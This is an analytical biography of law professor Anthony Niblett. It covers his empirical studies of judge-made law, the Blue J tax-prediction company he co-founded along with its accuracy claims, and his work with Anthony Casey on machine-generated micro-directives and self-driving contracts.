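# Anthony Niblett: law and economics scholar and co-founder of Blue J

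## Training in law and economics and early research on courts, to 2016

Anthony Niblett is a professor of law at the University of Toronto, where he holds the Donald Harrison Chair in AI and Technology, according to his law faculty profile, *Anthony Niblett*. He also co-founded Blue J, which makes AI software for tax and legal professionals.

Niblett earned degrees in law and commerce from the University of Melbourne in 2003, both with first-class honours, according to the CV published by the University of Toronto Faculty of Law. He then went to Harvard on a Frank Knox Memorial Fellowship and earned an MA (2006) and a PhD (2009) in economics. From 2009 to 2011 he was a Bigelow Fellow and Lecturer in Law at the University of Chicago Law School, a fixed-term fellowship. Toronto hired him as an assistant professor in 2011 and gave him tenure in 2016.

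That year he also became Canada Research Chair in Law, Economics, and Innovation, a federally funded post. It was a Tier 2 chair, one of 305 new and renewed chairs in that round, according to Ciccocioppo, who reported the award for the faculty. The government renewed it in December 2020, as the faculty announced in *Government of Canada makes largest investment in Canada Research Chairs Program* (2020).

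Law and economics is the study of legal rules through the incentives they create and the costs they impose. For example, an economist in this field might ask how liability for negligence affects the way people drive. The field also covers the legal process itself. Jolls (2008), in *Program Report*, includes the behaviour of judges among the law and economics topics studied by economists at the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Most of Niblett's early work is about judges.

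Judges matter to economists because in common-law countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, they make a good deal of the law. An appeal court decides a dispute, and its decision becomes a precedent, which later courts follow or must explain departing from. What judges make this way can take either of two forms. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule: its content is fixed before anyone gets into a car, and a driver can check it against the speedometer. A duty to drive reasonably is a standard, because only after the crash does a judge settle whether 80 was too fast on a wet road. The speed limit is easy to follow but crude, since 100 is reckless in fog. The duty to drive reasonably fits the fog, at the price of leaving the driver to guess. (Lawyers also say "rule" loosely, for any settled doctrine, and the "economic loss rule" below is an example.)

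### Why judge-made law might become efficient

In this literature, an arrangement is efficient when it maximizes the total gain to the people involved, however they divide it. People who can bargain easily will tend to reach such arrangements on their own. Where bargaining is difficult, the law has to substitute for the bargain, so it matters whether judges produce good substitutes.

Richard Posner, a Chicago scholar who later became a federal appeals judge, argued in 1973 that courts tend to produce efficient rules because appeal judges have career or other personal reasons to favour efficient outcomes. Paul Rubin and George Priest, writing separately in 1977, offered an argument that does not depend on what judges want. People who are losing money because of a wasteful rule have more reason to go to court than people who live under a sensible one, so wasteful rules come up for decision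 more often. Even if judges decided cases at random, they would overturn more bad rules than good ones, because the good ones would rarely be challenged.

Legal realists have long objected that judges have their own policy preferences and often follow them. One reply is that successive judges with different preferences may still collectively improve the law. In 2007, the Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer and Nicola Gennaioli developed a version of this reply, arguing that judges who distinguish an old case from a new one, rather than overruling it, keep its lesson and refine it.

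Nearly all of this work was theoretical. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer set out to test the theory on real decisions in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), a project that began while Niblett was still at Harvard. Two of the three had already published reasons to expect the law to improve.

### The economic loss rule, 1970 to 2005

They picked a doctrine on the border between contract and tort. Tort law covers wrongs such as negligence, and a victim can sue under it without having an agreement with the wrongdoer. In their example, a builder installs a house's windows carelessly and they let in the rain. The owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting the windows, because that loss is purely economic, and has to rely on the contract or a warranty. If the water also ruins the furniture, the owner can sue in tort because other property has been damaged.

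The economic case for this doctrine is that a buyer who worries about workmanship can ask for a warranty, and the two sides know their business better than a judge does. Posner made a similar point as a judge in 1990, when he called tort law "a superfluous and inapt tool for resolving purely commercial disputes". But the doctrine leaves some wronged people with nothing. In a 1965 New Jersey case, a man bought a defective carpet from a dealer that then went out of business. The manufacturer had given no warranty, but the court still let him recover in tort.

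In the working-paper version, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2008) gave four reasons for looking at construction:

- The disputes are commercial, and commercial law was what they wanted to know about.
- The industry is mature, so changes in the law are unlikely to reflect changes in building.
- Building does not seem to differ between states in ways that would call for different law.
- The doctrine was recent enough to trace from its beginnings and old enough to have produced plenty of appeals.

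If the law was going to settle anywhere, in other words, it ought to have settled here.

The researchers found 1,171 cases in a database search. They removed trial decisions and irrelevant material and split cases that contained several disputes, which left 461 state appellate decisions from 1970 to 2005. They read all of them and recorded who was suing whom, whether the parties had a contract, and whether the court applied the doctrine or made an exception. Reading the doctrine directly from the opinions avoided a common problem in this kind of research. Disputes that reach an appeal are not a random sample, so counting who wins is a poor guide to what the law is.

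They still had to decide what "efficient" would look like, and they set out three candidates:

- On the strict view, courts should allow no exceptions at all, and so exceptions should dwindle over time.
- On the middle view, courts should allow only the exceptions that most states accept, such as fraud or damage to other property. The "idiosyncratic" exceptions, which some courts adopt and others reject, should die out.
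- On the broad view, judges know things about each case that no researcher can code, and the right answer depends on those facts.

Courts made exceptions in 171 of the 461 cases, or 37 per cent. Of these, 114 were generally recognised and 57 were idiosyncratic. Exceptions became rarer through the 1970s and 1980s, reached a low in the early 1990s and then became more common. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about a tenth of all cases by the mid-1990s and then rose. This U-shaped trend matters most for the theory, and it is evidence against both the strict view and the middle one.

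Niblett and colleagues remark that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged on the doctrine with its generally recognised exceptions. A finding that a body of law is settled or unsettled may therefore depend on when the data end.

The evidence for the late rise is also weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The rise in idiosyncratic exceptions between 1995 and 2005 has a t-statistic of 1.83, which is significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. The paper also reports a wider count, which adds 61 cases in which a court accepted such an exception in principle but found that the facts did not fit it. On that count the rise is significant at 5 per cent but the earlier fall is no longer significant, so there is less convergence to explain. The courts do not settle on one version of the doctrine on either count.

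They concede that their methods cannot test the broad view if it is stretched far enough, but they can show how much its defenders have to assume. Colorado courts held that builders owe homeowners a duty in tort, while courts in neighbouring Utah held, on similar facts, that they do not. In 1999, Florida's highest court imposed a duty on architects that earlier Florida decisions had denied. A defender of the broad view has to believe that hidden facts justify each of these differences.

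Dissents make that harder to believe. A judge dissented in 11 of the 57 cases with idiosyncratic exceptions (19 per cent), against 10 of the 114 with generally recognised ones (9 per cent). The dissenters had the same file as the majority, so facts invisible to researchers do not explain why they disagreed. The numbers are small, but they probably understate the disagreement if state judges resemble the federal judges in Epstein, Landes and Posner's *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), who sometimes did not dissent even when they thought the majority was wrong.

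Courts drifted away from the doctrine partly because plaintiffs adapted. As courts barred negligence claims, more plaintiffs alleged fraud or misrepresentation, which explains some of the rise in generally recognised exceptions. It does not explain the idiosyncratic exceptions, because courts were adopting ones that other courts had already considered and rejected, rather than responding to novel arguments.

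The authors claim only mild support for the idea that sympathy for weak plaintiffs, such as homeowners, played a part. Courts used idiosyncratic exceptions in 17.6 per cent of cases where a weak plaintiff faced a strong defendant, and in 7.4 per cent where both sides were strong. But the rate was also 17.6 per cent when a strong plaintiff faced a weak defendant, which sympathy would not explain.

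The differences between states are the finding hardest to reconcile with the view that the law was converging on a right answer. New York courts made exceptions in 16 per cent of their cases and California courts in 53 per cent. Exceptions were becoming rarer in California and more common in Florida. Niblett and colleagues found that the pattern was not explained by region, economic growth, the way states choose their judges or the judges' political leanings. Experience helped a little, as states with more of these cases used fewer idiosyncratic exceptions, and a state's first ten decisions contained more of them than its later ones. But even the states with the most cases were using idiosyncratic exceptions more often by the end of the period.

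These findings do a fair amount of damage to the ambitious version of the efficiency thesis, which holds that commercial law everywhere reaches good rules within a generation. Weaker versions survive. Niblett and his co-authors grant that courts would converge faster on less contested doctrines, and in the working paper they allow that a rule might keep changing as judges learn from new facts without being inefficient. The decisions were not random either, since in about 88 per cent of cases courts either applied the doctrine or made a generally recognised exception. A builder who worked in one state might have found the law there quite settled.

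### Judges who disagree

In the 2010 study, Niblett and his co-authors compared whole states, without data on individual judges, and found that politics explained nothing. His next projects included data on individual judges, and in these politics began to explain some of the results.

In *Tracking inconsistent judicial behavior* (2013), Niblett studied 174 California Court of Appeal decisions on whether to enforce an arbitration clause as written. Such a clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. He mapped the facts of each case and compared it with every earlier one to see whether the court had treated like cases alike. On average, a decision was inconsistent with about a quarter of the relevant precedents. Inconsistency was much more likely when the judges who decided the two cases had conflicting political views.

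Published decisions were also more likely to clash with precedents, especially unpublished ones. This is partly because California's court rules generally bar lawyers and judges from citing unpublished opinions, so judges can hardly be faulted for not following them. The link with politics has no such innocent explanation, but it is still a correlation from one court and one kind of clause, and the measure depends on how well the coded facts capture what made two cases alike.

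He then worked with Albert Yoon, a Toronto colleague, to study how judges use precedent when they openly disagree. In *Judicial disharmony*, Niblett and Yoon (2015) compared the precedents cited by each side in every published federal appeals decision from 2001 to 2005 that included a dissent. The two sides mostly cited different cases. Precedents cited by only one side leaned towards the politics of the judge who wrote that side's opinion, while those cited by both leaned neither way.

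The judges disagreed about which law bound them, a deeper disagreement than one over how to interpret it. The citations cannot show whether a judge chose the result first and then looked for support, or sincerely found some precedents more relevant and reached the result from them.

Dissents are also unusual. Larsen and Devins (2026), in *The Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals*, note that appeals judges have always been more reluctant than Supreme Court justices to write separately, so a sample of dissents captures the sharper disagreements. In 2016 Niblett and Yoon therefore studied unanimous decisions and again found appeals judges favouring Supreme Court precedents from justices with politics like their own. Later work on citations suggests that the pattern varies with the level of the court. *Ideological Determinants of Citations to Supreme Court Precedent across the Federal Judiciary*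 (2022) reports that appeals courts cite a precedent less as the Supreme Court moves away from the ideology it had when it set that precedent, while trial courts cite it more.

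## Co-founding Blue J and predicting tax rulings, 2014 to 2026

Niblett had studied judges by recording the facts of old cases and looking for patterns in how courts decided them. Blue J began by using the same kind of data to estimate how a court would decide a new case. Its customers were accountants and lawyers who needed an answer before a court had ruled.

In 2014, IBM held a contest at the University of Toronto for students and startups to find commercial uses for Watson, the computer system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Benjamin Alarie, a tax law professor and associate dean, helped judge it. Lexology's company profile, *Blue J Legal*, and Sorenson's report for the university both trace the business to this contest, but Alarie says in Toronto Life's *Torontonians who are shaking up the tech sector* that he and his co-founders already had the idea and the contest was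 "the catalyst". He then taught a course on tax law and computer science, which ended with a clunky prototype.

The company dates from 2015 and has four founders:

- Benjamin Alarie, the chief executive, holds the Osler Chair in Business Law at Toronto and is on leave from the university.
- Albert Yoon, who worked with Niblett on the studies of dissent, is a Toronto professor of law and economics and the company's senior academic adviser.
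- Brett Janssen, the chief technology officer, used to develop business software at IBM. Alarie also calls him the first hire.
- Anthony Niblett has the title of co-founder, and no other, on the website of Blue J.

In 2014 Alarie approached Niblett and Yoon, colleagues with strong technical expertise, according to U of T Magazine's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Lawyer*. The three professors each put in a little money and worked on the company in the evenings and at weekends. By March 2015 Niblett was giving a talk called "Teaching a Computer to Think Like a Lawyer", according to his CV. In a July 2016 interview, Etopia News' *Legal innovator Anthony Niblett discusses Blue J Legal’s machine learning research tool*, he described the test version of the research tool and said that three of the Big Four accounting firms were trying it. Niblett was a founder and researcher who also helped explain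 the product in public, but it is less clear how much of the software he designed.

### How the software predicted a ruling

The early product, Tax Foresight, dealt with questions that have two possible answers, such as whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. The answer affects who pays which taxes, and the law on it is a standard: courts weigh many facts, and no single one decides the matter. The software worked in five steps:

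1. Researchers collected past decisions on the question. Niblett said in 2016 that the company had 600 on employees and contractors.
2. People read each decision and recorded its facts, such as who controlled the worker's schedule, along with the result.
3. A statistical model worked out which combinations of facts went with which result. As Blue J (2018) explained, it did not have to assume in advance how the facts add up, as a standard regression does.
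4. The user answered 20 to 30 questions about a client's situation.
5. The software gave the likelier outcome with a percentage for its confidence, a written explanation and the five most relevant past cases.

The explanation read as if a lawyer had written it. In mid-2016 the legal technology blog Prism Legal reported that researchers wrote phrases and paragraphs in advance, and a set of rules assembled them to suit the user's answers. Alarie told the blog that 50 to 100 past cases were often enough for reasonably high confidence. But with 25 facts and only 60 cases, a flexible model can easily find accidental patterns, so a lot depends on how well it predicts cases that were not in its training data.

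Alarie, Niblett and Yoon published "Using Machine Learning to Predict Outcomes in Tax Law" in the *Canadian Business Law Journal* in 2016. Niblett gave talks under the same title that May and December at the Canadian Tax Foundation, which had invested in Blue J.

A case that Alarie worked through in a column for Bloomberg Tax shows what a user would see. Juan Ramirez managed a radio station in San Antonio for the network Univision and also appeared on air. When the station got into financial difficulty in 2005, he found new sponsors himself, agreed fees with them and promoted their products on air and at public events. Univision sent the invoices. Ramirez reported the $82,000 he made as freelance income, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, argued that he had earned it as an employee. He looks like an employee because Univision owned the station, without which he had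 little to sell, but like a freelancer because he decided how to do the work.

The model predicted with 95 per cent confidence that Ramirez was a contractor, and the US Tax Court had reached the same answer. Alarie then changed the facts. If Univision decided when and where Ramirez met sponsors and required weekly reports, the prediction stayed the same but confidence fell to 66 per cent. If Univision also picked the sponsors, the model predicted "employee" with 68 per cent confidence. An adviser could use this before a dispute arises to tell a client who wants to remain a contractor to keep choosing the sponsors.

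Alarie published the example after the ruling, though, and does not say whether the model's training data included the case. If it did, the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence that the model can predict rulings.

### What "90 per cent" measures

Alarie told Toronto Life that the software was right "about 90 per cent of the time". In 2016 Niblett put its accuracy at 95 per cent for the worker question, and Alarie said it exceeded 98 per cent for some questions. When Prism Legal asked what the numerator and denominator were, Alarie replied that there was no actual fraction, because the figure came from testing the model on cases outside its training data. But such a test does produce a fraction, the number of correct predictions over the number of cases tested.

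Blue J described the procedure using a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, with 700 to train the model and the other 300 to test it. This method is sound, but the company also said it could re-evaluate both the data and the weights if a test case gave an unexpected result. Every such correction lets the model learn from the test cases, so a second score on the same 300 would overstate its accuracy.

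Other company figures are harder to use as evidence of prediction. Blue J's *Worker Classification in the Gig Economy* reports 97 per cent agreement with the courts "over the entire database of decisions", which presumably includes the decisions used to train the model. A test of the company's employment-law tool is more concrete. Blue J counted 36 correct predictions in 40 cases, or 90 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77 to 96 per cent.

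*The Rise of the Robotic Tax Analyst* (Alarie, 2023) reviewed ten columns from 2022 that applied the models to tax disputes. Eight contained an explicit prediction, and of these, six had proved right and two were awaiting a result. The columns covered recently decided cases as well as pending ones, so some of the six correct predictions may not have been forecasts.

Even a sound accuracy figure of 90 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline. If courts found that the worker was an employee in 70 per cent of cases, someone who always guessed "employee" would be right 70 per cent of the time. Niblett's research on dismissed workers used a better baseline, lawyers' existing methods, which shows whether the tool improves on them. Canadian employers who dismiss someone without cause owe "reasonable notice" or pay in its place, and lawyers mostly estimate the notice period from length of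 service. Niblett's *Using Machine Learning to Predict Reasonable Notice Awards* found that such rules of thumb predict awards very badly and that machine learning does far better.

Outside researchers have come close to replicating the claim about workers. *The use of AI in legal systems* (2023) covered 538 Canadian and 217 Californian cases from 2002 to 2021, and simple models scored above 90 per cent on cases they had not seen. This makes Blue J's figure believable, but it also suggests that the high score reflects the question as much as the company's technology. Prediction worked less well for landlord and tenant disputes in *JusticeBot* (2023), which presents a method for building legal tools for the public. The study coded the facts of decisions by hand in much the same way, but its model had difficulty predicting new ones.

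Niblett explained in 2016 that predictions are more reliable where case law is more consistent, and that Canadian tax law is very consistent. In a 2013 study, he had found considerable inconsistency in California's arbitration cases, so he had reason to expect the method to work poorly in some fields.

### Cases that never reach a judge

Another objection is that decided cases are not a fair sample of disputes. When the answer is obvious, most cases settle or are never brought. Niblett avoided this problem in the economic loss study by not counting who won, but a prediction model is trained on those outcomes.

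Blue J could reasonably reply that customers want to know what a court would do, and that court decisions are the most direct evidence of that. A model that does well on disputes close enough to litigate might do even better on the easier questions that accountants handle every day. But its training data would include few easy cases, so this assumes that the patterns in litigated disputes also hold for easier ones.

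Widespread use of the software could make the sample of decided cases less representative. In Alarie's vision, as York University described it, a trial would be necessary only when the algorithm could not make a confident prediction, and the ruling would then go back into the training data. After some years, the only new decisions would be about disputes the model could not predict confidently. Courts would no longer check its confident predictions, even if social attitudes or working arrangements had changed.

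The model also starts from facts that a judge has already found and written down, while a lawyer has only the client's version. Alarie acknowledges that the predictions depend on assumed facts, and two of the ten columns from 2022 made no explicit prediction, usually because the facts were too uncertain. In *AI and the nature of disagreement* (2024), Niblett and Yoon argue that AI can help when parties misunderstand how a well-defined rule applies to them, but may help less when they disagree about what happened or which rule governs. Much of the evidence about what happened is private and can't be found in public case law, which is a substantial limit because many lawsuits are about who is telling the truth.

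### Forecasts for regulation and legal practice

The three professors thought prediction could do more than help a client prepare for court. In 2016 they presented "Regulation by Machine" at the NIPS machine learning conference in Barcelona, arguing that legal scholars had concentrated on how to regulate automated systems and neglected the use of machine learning to regulate people. Niblett's CV lists a best paper award from the conference's symposium on machine learning and the law that year, presumably for this paper.

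In a talk reported in Slaw's *Machines Regulating Humans* (2017), Alarie argued that if the law is whatever courts do, then an accurate prediction of what courts will do is a statement of the law, and the algorithm in effect becomes the law. A massage therapist, for example, could find out in minutes whether the tax authorities should treat her as an employee. People would still decide borderline cases, but Alarie expected lower costs, more consistent judgments and less human bias.

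The weak step is the last one. A model learns from the decisions judges actually made, including any bias in them, and it can apply a bad pattern as consistently as a good one. (Whether a prediction should ever replace a judgment is a separate question, which Niblett took up later.)

Alarie, Niblett and Yoon write in *Data Analytics and Tax Law* (2019) that taxpayers can use the tools to work out what they owe where the law is vague, and that the IRS can use them to identify the people least likely to comply.

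Their forecast for the legal profession came in between. Alarie, Niblett and Yoon (2018), in *How artificial intelligence will affect the practice of law*, expected several changes in the short run:

- The law would become more transparent.
- Disputes would end more efficiently.
- Access to justice would improve.
- Law firms would find it harder to bill by the hour and to rely on many junior lawyers working under a few partners.

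They declined to say much about the longer term.

By 2026, some evidence supported the claim about efficiency. Travis Thompson, a California tax lawyer who uses Blue J, called it "a paradigm shift for the tax industry", and U of T Magazine reported that work that once took hours now took minutes. Alarie said that the professional's job had moved from finding the answer to evaluating it and advising the client. This testimony comes from the seller and a satisfied customer, and it doesn't show whether clients pay less or settle sooner.

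Blue J's history suggests that its product does little to improve access to justice directly. The company targeted accounting firms because they were a bigger market than tax litigators, and both Alarie and Thompson say the product does not suit the average taxpayer, who would not know what to ask. Cheaper research may still help the public if firms pass on the savings through lower fees.

All three authors co-founded a company selling the kind of tool whose effects they were forecasting. Niblett has spoken openly about his role, including in the 2016 interview, and his biography on the company's website describes his work there as a complement to his academic work. His university CV lists no position at Blue J. The overlap between the authors' business and their research is a reason to give outside tests, such as the one on 538 Canadian cases, more weight than the company's own. It does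 not make the forecasts wrong, and Niblett probably understands the technology better for having helped to start the company.

### From prediction to a tax chatbot

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. In January 2023 Alarie listed four technologies that he expected to matter for tax research that year, with prediction first and language models last. Blue J launched a language-model product for tax research the same year, and it soon became the company's main business.

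The likely reason is the labour that the prediction system required. Every new topic needed its own questionnaire and its own set of coded cases, and in 2022 the company still relied on people to read and tag the cases, as the Future of Law Lab at Toronto noted. A language model can work directly from the text of statutes, rulings and guidance, and a user can type a question that nobody at the company anticipated. Once customers could ask about almost anything in tax, a large and current library of tax sources was worth more than the hand-coded cases, which covered a few dozen facts about a few questions.

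The change made accuracy harder to measure. Blue J could check a prediction against the court's ruling, but it has no equivalent check for a research answer. Jackman Law's *U of T spinout led by Benjamin Alarie raises $167-million* (2025) quotes a newspaper report that the answers were at least 95 per cent accurate by December 2024. U of T Magazine gives a figure of 99.9 per cent, according to users. Users can report only the mistakes they notice, so the second figure is closer to the share of answers that drew no complaint.

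Blue J still attracted customers and investors. It raised US$122 million (C$167.4 million) in August 2025, when it had about 2,500 customers and a valuation of roughly US$300 million. On 10 November 2026 it announced another US$176 million (C$249 million), led by the investment firm JMI Equity. Balakrishnan (2026), in *AI tax firm Blue J’s valuation jumps past $1B with new investment*, put the new valuation at more than US$700 million (over C$1 billion) and the number of customers at 6,500.

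Part of the money raised in 2026 went to existing shareholders instead of the company. Alarie told Riehl (2026) in *AI tax research platform Blue J raises $176-million USD Series E* that the round bought out some "long holders" and included a small amount for long-term employees. He did not say how much, and Riehl does not identify the sellers.

The company plans to spend its share on an office in the United Kingdom and on software that drafts memos and replies to tax authorities. Balakrishnan (2026) reports in *AI tax firm Blue J partners with Deloitte* that nine days after the announcement, Deloitte Canada agreed to connect its 150 internal AI tools to Blue J's tax library. Thomson Reuters, which had signed an exclusive partnership with Blue J within a year of the first prototype, now sells a competing AI product for tax and audit.

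## Work with Anthony Casey on laws and contracts applied by machine, from 2014

Blue J's early software estimated how a court would rule on a client's facts under existing law. While helping to start the company, Niblett was also working with Anthony Casey, a professor at the University of Chicago Law School, on how lawmakers might use the same kind of technology. Their first joint article, in 2014, was about whistleblower lawsuits. By November 2015 they had drafted a much more ambitious one, in which they predicted that machines would take over the job of turning a law's general purpose into instructions for particular people.

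### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) treated lawmakers' choice between rules and standards largely as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to work out its content in advance, but a standard costs more for people to interpret and for judges to apply. People are also more likely to comply if they can find out cheaply what the law requires before they act.

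Whether a rule is cheaper than a standard therefore depends heavily on how often people use it. If a rule costs $500,000 more to write than a standard but saves $5 in advice and court time whenever someone applies it, it pays for itself after 100,000 uses. A speed limit on a busy road easily reaches that number, but a rule for a situation that comes up twice a decade does not.

Kaplow kept this question separate from how detailed a law should be. A legislature could in principle fix a different speed limit in advance for every combination of driver, road and weather, but finding the right numbers would cost too much and no driver could read the result. Casey and Niblett claim that technology will remove both obstacles.

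### From a goal to a command

The new form of law that Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, describe is the micro-directive, a specific instruction that a machine derives from a law's general goal for one person in one situation. The *Indiana Law Journal* published the article in 2017, a year after their shorter piece "Self-Driving Laws". A micro-directive takes three steps:

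1. Lawmakers enact a goal.
2. A machine predicts which conduct would serve the goal in each situation, and so builds up "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios".
3. When someone faces a choice, the machine picks the command that fits and sends it before the person acts.

In a hypothetical example, a legislature wants to minimize the combined cost of travel time and crashes on a 60-kilometre stretch of highway, and it values an hour of a driver's time at $30. For each speed, the machine multiplies a particular driver's chance of crashing by the damage a crash would do, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $300,000 crash counts as $3.

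| Speed | Time cost | Crash cost, dry road | Total, dry road | Crash cost, fog | Total, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | $30.00 | $1.00 | $31.00 | $4.00 | $34.00 |
| 80 km/h | $22.50 | $3.00 | $25.50 | $9.00 | $31.50 |
| 100 km/h | $18.00 | $6.00 | $24.00 | $25.00 | $43.00 |

The dashboard shows a speed limit of 100 on a clear day and 80 in fog, and the driver never sees the calculation. A real system could set any limit and use many more facts. Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, quotes an example from Casey and Niblett with a limit of 51.2 miles per hour.

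The law in this example looks like a standard when the legislature passes it and like a rule when it reaches the driver. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, Casey argued in his 2017 Coase Lecture at Chicago that the distinction between rules and standards had never rested on a coherent principle and that technology was making this more evident.

Casey and Niblett already see early forms of the micro-directive on the road. A yield sign is a standard, a stop sign is a clunky rule, and a smart traffic light adjusts to the traffic and signals only stop or go. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) gives another present-day example, the takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. The notice is a loose fit because it arrives after someone has posted the material and comes from a copyright owner with an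 interest in the outcome. The traffic light is closer to what Casey and Niblett have in mind, though it governs an unusually simple choice.

John McGinnis, another legal scholar, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. In *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, published in Law & Liberty, he argues that computers make the law easier to find and predict, which reduces the harm caused by the uncertainty of standards. In his view, this favours standards and judge-made law, which can evolve as courts meet new facts. Blue J's early product fits McGinnis's account at least as well as Niblett's own, because it left the standard in place and made it easier to predict.

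### Agreeing on the goal

The speeds in the table assume that the legislature values an hour of travel time at $30. If it values an hour at $10 instead, the best speed falls to 80 on a dry road and 60 in fog, with the same machine and the same crash data. If it ignores travel time and aims only to reduce accidents, the best speed is zero.

Casey and Niblett made this last point in a 2019 essay on personalised law, meaning law that varies with the characteristics and circumstances of the person it applies to. They argue that anyone making such a law must decide what it is for, and how and when to tell people what it requires. At present, legislators can set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour without saying how much weight they give to safety, fuel and pollution. They would have to specify those weights before an algorithm could personalise the limit. Casey and Niblett conclude that the main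 barrier to personalised law will be people's inability to agree on what a law should achieve, rather than a lack of data or technology.

This is probably the most persuasive part of their joint work, but it makes the death of rules and standards look less likely. Their example is criminal sentencing. Someone who wants retribution and someone who wants deterrence would look at different facts about the offender, but both can vote for a vague sentencing law that leaves the matter to judges. Casey and Niblett accept that conventional lawmaking may survive where there is no consensus about purpose, and much of politics lacks that consensus.

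They also describe a shortcut in which lawmakers who cannot agree on a goal train a machine on past rulings and enact its predictions. Their example is whether a worker is an employee or a contractor, the question Blue J started with. It is hard to say how much weight tax law should give to revenue, employment and fairness, but fairly easy to see how judges have ruled. Casey and Niblett acknowledge that this method would share the weaknesses of prediction software, including copied bias and a shrinking supply of new cases.

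It is also unclear how a machine should decide cases on which judges would disagree. If the model predicts that 60 per cent of judges would hold a defendant liable, a machine that follows the majority turns a 60 per cent risk of liability into a certainty. It could award 60 per cent of the damages instead, but that would be a dramatic change in legal doctrine.

Their best evidence that a machine can serve a stated goal comes from bail decisions. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018, mainly from New York data, that a machine-learning model assessed risk more accurately than judges. Using it could reduce both the number of people detained and the crimes committed by those released.

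But that study depended on disagreement among judges. Researchers can see what released defendants do but not what detained ones would have done, so Kleinberg and his colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones. A single algorithm would remove that variation, and Casey and Niblett suggest that it might have to add some randomness to keep learning. They concede that citizens may be squeamish about deliberately arbitrary treatment.

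### Judges, lawyers and officials

Where lawmakers agree on a goal, judges would lose much of their role, because the machine would determine what the law requires before anyone acted. Lawyers would spend less time telling clients what a vague law probably means. Legislators would have a harder job, though Casey and Niblett think administrative agencies are the most likely public source of personalised law.

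Casey and Niblett would let officials correct obvious mistakes but want to minimize human intervention where predictability matters. A command that looks wrong may rest on a real pattern people had missed, and letting officials step in afterwards brings back the discretion the system was supposed to remove.

The dangers they raise include loss of privacy, because the machine needs a great deal of personal data, and discrimination that enters through that data. They also worry that a private company supplying the software might favour its allies or hide how its product works, so they want the government to provide the system or regulate the provider.

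Evasion is a further problem, especially in tax. Someone who knows exactly where the line is can arrange their affairs to fall just inside it. As a partial solution, Casey and Niblett suggest fixing the law in advance but revealing its content only after the taxpayer has acted. That makes loopholes harder to find, but it removes the advance notice that made micro-directives attractive.

A state may have another reason to value some vagueness. In *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (2021, revised November 2025), Almendares and Gilbert argue that when a state does not enforce a rule, people learn that it lacks the capacity to do so and can break the law to some extent without being punished. Failure to enforce a standard is harder to interpret, so people may keep complying. The paper is not about micro-directives, but an instruction to drive at 80 is as clear as any rule, so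 a government that sent out millions of such instructions and enforced few of them would reveal its lack of capacity.

### Self-driving contracts

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *Self-Driving Contracts*, applied the idea to private agreements. They expected faster progress there, because people are more sceptical of constant monitoring when the government does it. A self-driving contract has three elements:

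1. The parties agree only on broad objectives.
2. A machine turns these into specific terms at the time of performance.
3. The terms depend on information that the machine gathers after the parties have signed.

Casey and Niblett's main example is car insurance. A driver lets the insurer put a device in her car that records how fast, how far and when she drives and how she brakes. Software then adjusts her premium. Neither side knew at the start how risky a driver she was, but they had in effect agreed on how the premium would depend on that risk. She may start leaving earlier for work to lower her premium. Casey and Niblett call these programs primitive because they changed only future premiums and let the driver opt out. A more advanced version would tell her, as she drove, how to reduce the risk.

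A self-driving contract writes its own terms, which a court still has to enforce, whereas a "smart contract" carries out its terms automatically, for instance by releasing a payment. The parties to a self-driving contract would have less need to renegotiate, because the machine would already have updated the terms for whatever had happened. A party would break the contract by disobeying the machine's latest instruction.

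The obvious objection is that nobody can agree to a term that does not exist yet. Casey and Niblett reply that courts already enforce standards whose content a judge supplies later, as well as terms on page 80 of a contract that nobody has read. The comparison with standards is the better one, but a judge who decides what "reasonable rent" means has no stake in the answer, whereas an insurer that runs the pricing software does. The comparison with unread terms is weaker because those terms existed when the customer signed, and a lawyer or a consumer group could have checked them.

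Casey and Niblett see this difficulty and call the choice and governance of providers the central challenge for the law. They predict a market in independent companies that write or certify contract software, which might grow out of arbitration and insurance. They also distinguish deals between sophisticated businesses from consumer contracts. Two large companies can hire someone to inspect the code, but a driver offered a discount by an insurer probably can't.

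### Would it still be law?

Casey and Niblett predicted the death of rules and standards. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, answer that this would end law itself. They understand law as ordering social life through general rules, so a society that sends each person separate commands for each situation has replaced law with management.

Endicott and Yeung accept that general rules are not always sensible. A rule covers some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct, and officials may apply it capriciously. They still defend the rule of law, on two principles. The principle of private agency is that the state must treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves in certain crucial respects. The principle of public agency is that the community must act through officials and institutions that can show their reasons. They accept personalised commands where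 these principles allow them, but not as a general replacement for law.

Part of this dispute is about the word "law", and Casey and Niblett have a fair answer on that point. They point out in the 2019 essay that negligence law, in theory, already takes into account every relevant fact about a person's situation. On that view, personalisation is an old ambition that technology makes more achievable. Endicott and Yeung agree that every legal system needs particular commands, such as a court order to pay damages, as well as general rules.

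The argument about public agency is harder to answer. A judge who orders someone to pay has to take responsibility for the decision and can explain it. If a machine finds a pattern in the data and sets a driver's speed limit at 51.2, the state has decided only that people must obey the machine. Casey and Niblett reply to this kind of worry that a judge's brain is even more of a black box than an algorithm, and that a judge may have invented the reasons in a written opinion after deciding. Niblett's studies of judges and politics give him some grounds for saying so. Casey and Niblett would publish the machine's goal, explain how people programmed it and chose its data, and audit the results. An audit could show that the limits save lives overall, but a driver would still have no reason for a particular limit and no official to argue with.

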